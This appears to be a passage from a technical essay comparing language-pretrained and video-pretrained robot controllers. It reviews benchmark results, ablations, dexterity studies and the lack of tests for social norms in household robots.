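If language training is so useful, a model that understands pictures and text better should also control a robot better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this by putting nine vision-language models into the same simple controller and training each on the same simulated tasks. They also trained three of the networks from random weights:

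| Network | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, random weights | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

The Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five. It is measured over 1,000 attempts in a scene whose colours differ from those in training. SimplerEnv has four tasks, such as picking up a carrot or stacking cubes, with 24 trials of each. All three networks did far worse without pretraining, which agrees with the RT-2 result.

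Among the pretrained models, higher scores on questions about pictures predicted better robot control only on the Calvin test, where the correlation was 0.84. It was −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. The smallest model, KosMos-2, had the highest SimplerEnv score, 60 per cent, while the largest, with 31 billion weights, scored 45 per cent. These figures come from only nine models, and with 96 SimplerEnv trials each, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that models that are better at answering questions about pictures are generally better at controlling robots.

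Zhang and colleagues identify vision, not language, as the main bottleneck. When they froze the part of the network that processes pictures, the larger Qwen model's Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 2.82 and PaliGemma's from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings had little effect. This shows that the visual part needs more adjustment for robot work. It doesn't show that language is dispensable, because the frozen embeddings retained what was learned in pretraining and the layers that combine the words were still being trained.

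Another experiment helps explain what the visual part was missing. The researchers trained a Qwen model to predict movements from pictures of real robots, then froze its visual part while turning the model into a controller. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6 to 45.7 per cent when both the visual and language parts had learned from the movements, but stayed at 28 per cent when only the language part had. A robot needs to know exactly where a mug's handle is to pick it up, while answering a question about the mug may require only recognising it.

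Training a model to answer questions about robots didn't close this gap. Zhang and colleagues tried datasets about distances, directions and whether a grasp would succeed, but the resulting controllers did no better than the originals and usually did slightly worse. However, *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points from a different kind of continued pretraining for robot tasks, in a comparison where only the vision-language model's weights differed.

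Tests with other designs also suggest that robots need something question-answering scores don't measure. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three vision-language models on real robots and found that larger ones weren't consistently better. Only PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), controllers worked well when they used visual information from the network's early layers, particularly when the researchers kept the main network frozen.

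### Starting from video

Researchers have also begun building robot controllers on networks that generate video. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls these controllers world-action models. To explain their appeal, it cites an argument that a vision-language-action model has learned what objects are from pictures and text, but learns physics only from robot actions. A video generator has already had to learn how a scene changes over time.

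*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such controller, OpenWAM-α, which combines a video generator of 5 billion weights with an action network of 1 billion. Over ten rounds, the two networks refine random noise into a short video of the future and a series of movements. They share information in each round, so the movements and the predicted video have to match. This takes about 0.17 seconds. The training data consisted of about 6,400 hours of recordings from real robots, simulated robots and cameras worn by people doing everyday tasks.

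This system uses text at every stage, although it otherwise sounds close to what LeCun wants, apart from predicting images in detail. The video generator had learned to make videos from written descriptions. Instructions reach the robot through umT5, a network trained on text, and the researchers discarded recordings from the worn cameras whose written descriptions were missing or invalid. Genie Envisioner, another system in the survey, also uses a video generator that takes instructions in words. These designs replace the language model as the core of the controller but keep text as training data. V-JEPA 2-AC went further by taking its goals as photographs.

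Many of these systems have taken the same test, LIBERO-Plus, which alters simulated household tasks by moving the camera, rewording the instruction or changing the lighting, for example. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which introduces a rival test, counts 10,030 tasks in it. Wang and colleagues collected these success rates:

| Controller | Type | Camera moved | Instruction reworded | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
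| Qwen-RobotManip | Vision-language-action | 87.2% | 85.6% | 89.0% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 78.4% | 80.8% | 84.4% |
| ABot-M0.5 | World-action | 70.5% | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| ImageWAM | World-action, predicts one image | 80.8% | 91.4% | 83.1% |
| OpenWAM-α | World-action | 33.8% | 88.0% | 69.2% |
| π0 | Vision-language-action | 13.8% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Fast-WAM | World-action | 16.4% | 68.9% | 51.5% |

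*Faster-WAM* (2026) reports a score of 85.7 per cent for π0.5 on the same test, so small differences mean little here. The best controllers of the two types are less than six points apart, while the best and worst within each type differ by more than 30. Wang and colleagues attribute much of OpenWAM-α's weakness to training recordings that showed too few single-armed robots from too few camera angles. The choice of robot recordings can therefore matter more than whether the controller started from language or from video.

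Results on other tests are mixed too. OpenWAM-α came first on EBench, which uses two-armed robots on wheels. But vision-language-action models came first on RoboDojo and on a version of RoboTwin that trains robots in tidy scenes and tests them in cluttered, varied ones. Wang and colleagues' overall comparison suggests that video-based controllers work better in familiar settings and vision-language-action models work better in new ones.

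### A closer comparison

These systems differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of a gap between them comes from language. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the differences by training several starting networks with the same method. Each controller learned to copy recorded movements and to predict an abstract description of the coming scene. They removed the prediction part after training.

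| Starting network | What it had learned from | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | Making and editing images from text | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| DINOv2-L | Images without text | 96.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Images and text | 96.6% | 81.1% |

The three controllers, an image generator, a vision-language model and a network without text, performed almost equally on ordinary LIBERO, where each made 2,000 attempts at familiar tasks. On 1,506 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the image generator and the vision-language model differed by 18 successes, which could easily be chance. The network without text was about ten points behind.

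Those ten points can't be attributed to the lack of language training alone, because DINOv2-L was also much smaller, with 304 million weights against 1.1 billion and 2 billion, and was connected to the action network differently. Yu and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The DINOv2-L controller also used some language, since a separate text encoder supplied the instructions. The result does show that a robot can learn familiar tasks very well with a visual network trained without captions.

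In the same study, Yu and colleagues also replaced a pretrained video generator's weights with random ones, and success on ordinary LIBERO fell from about 97 per cent to between 71 and 84 per cent. Much of the loss in the RT-2 and VLM4VLA ablations that started from random weights could therefore have come from losing visual pretraining. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to pretrain two networks of the same size on the same pictures, one with the accompanying text and one without, and then train both on the same robot data.

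Language and prediction also work well together. Teaching the Qwen controller to predict the coming scene raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 77.0 to 81.1 per cent. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compared four ways of adding such predictions and found that all four improved performance on long tasks in unfamiliar scenes, by 1.3 to 3.7 per cent. These modest gains support Feng and colleagues' proposal to combine language models with world models instead of choosing between them.

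### Following instructions

Yu and colleagues' vision-language controller did worse than the image generator and a video generator on LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, where one might expect language training to help most. It succeeded on 71.7 per cent of these tasks, compared with 84.8 per cent for the image generator and 92.6 per cent for the video generator. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another video-based controller, which scored 91.1 per cent with reworded instructions but only 51.2 per cent when the camera moved.

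One possible reason is that robot training damages a vision-language model's grasp of language. The training repeats the same few sentences thousands of times while changing all the model's weights, whereas a video-based controller like OpenWAM-α keeps its text encoder frozen. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* offers some support. When the network that processed language also had to predict the future, success on reworded tasks fell by up to 2.9 per cent, but designs that separated the two functions avoided a notable drop. If this damage is the reason, developers could protect the knowledge of language by training the controller differently.

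A less flattering explanation is that many controllers hardly use the instruction. LIBERO-Plus found that some models ignored it completely. A robot that has only ever done one task in a particular scene can recognise the scene and repeat the task whatever it is told, so its score will look as if it understood every paraphrase.

A good test of instruction following needs a scene where several actions are possible and only the instruction determines which one is right. RT-2 could move the apple to any of several symbols, and π0.5 had to pick the named object. Web training helped both models with unfamiliar names and ideas. A score on reworded LIBERO tasks is much weaker evidence of what language training contributes.

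Robots with similar success rates can also differ in how they do a task. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that video-based controllers often made more progress towards the right object than vision-language-action models, and disturbed other objects less. The study covered only simulations and can't establish that predicting the future caused the difference. But knocking over fewer things is useful in a crowded room, even if the success rate stays the same.

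### Grip, force and timing

Language has contributed least to robots' physical skills. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube by reinforcement learning in simulation. The hand used no language model, and an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. It finished the hardest scrambles only about 20 per cent of the time, but its skill was remarkable, and it could not have learned that skill from a written description.

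A robot can also learn delicate work from few demonstrations. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues taught a pair of cheap robot arms to slot a battery into a remote control and open a small condiment cup, with success rates of 80 to 90 per cent after about ten minutes of demonstrations per task. The controller, called ACT, took no instructions in words and needed none, because the researchers trained a separate network for each task. A single network that does many tasks needs someone to tell it which one to do.

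Large language-based controllers have struggled to react quickly. The biggest RT-2 model produced one to three actions a second, and even at the faster rate, a dropped glass would fall more than half a metre between actions. Newer systems get around this by outputting a series of movements at once, but a robot that carries out the series without looking can still react too late if something slips.

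Practice can improve these skills without more training on text. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, which learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections as well as from demonstrations. Learning from attempts and corrections more than doubled the number of times per hour it completed some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. The result fits Sutton's view that physical skill comes from experience, and it also fits Patel's view, because π*0.6 started from a pretrained vision-language model and human demonstrations before it practised.

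### Chores are not manners

None of the experiments above measures whether a robot follows social norms in a home or workplace. The tests that *VLA-GAUGE* lists for comparison, including several versions of LIBERO, measure whether a robot still succeeds when the objects, lighting or instructions change. A robot that puts a mug on a plate passes even if someone was still drinking from the mug. RT-2's task with the person in glasses comes closer, but the robot only had to recognise the right person, not keep a polite distance or wait for a conversation to end.

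TidyBot, a 2023 project by Jimmy Wu and colleagues, came closer to handling a case like the widow's bedroom. A language model read a few examples of where a user kept things, such as light shirts in the drawer and dark ones in the wardrobe, and inferred a general rule. In real rooms the robot put away 85 per cent of objects correctly. But it relied on the examples the user supplied, so unless one of them covered the clothes of someone who had died, it would presumably hang the cardigan in the wardrobe.

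ASIMOV and EgoNormia do test judgments about safety and manners, but they score a model's answers rather than compare the behaviour of robots trained with and without language. That comparison would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could train controllers like those of Yu and colleagues on the same recordings of people tidying, then put them in rooms where ordinary tidying would be a mistake, such as the widow's bedroom, a living room with a half-finished jigsaw, or an office where a colleague has left her notes spread out in order. The owners would judge the results without knowing which controller had tidied their room.

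Language training would probably help in such a test, because text contains the reasons for leaving these things alone. But the gain might be small unless the researchers also improved how the robot looks at a room, because the models in the NormAct scenes often overlooked norms they had learned.
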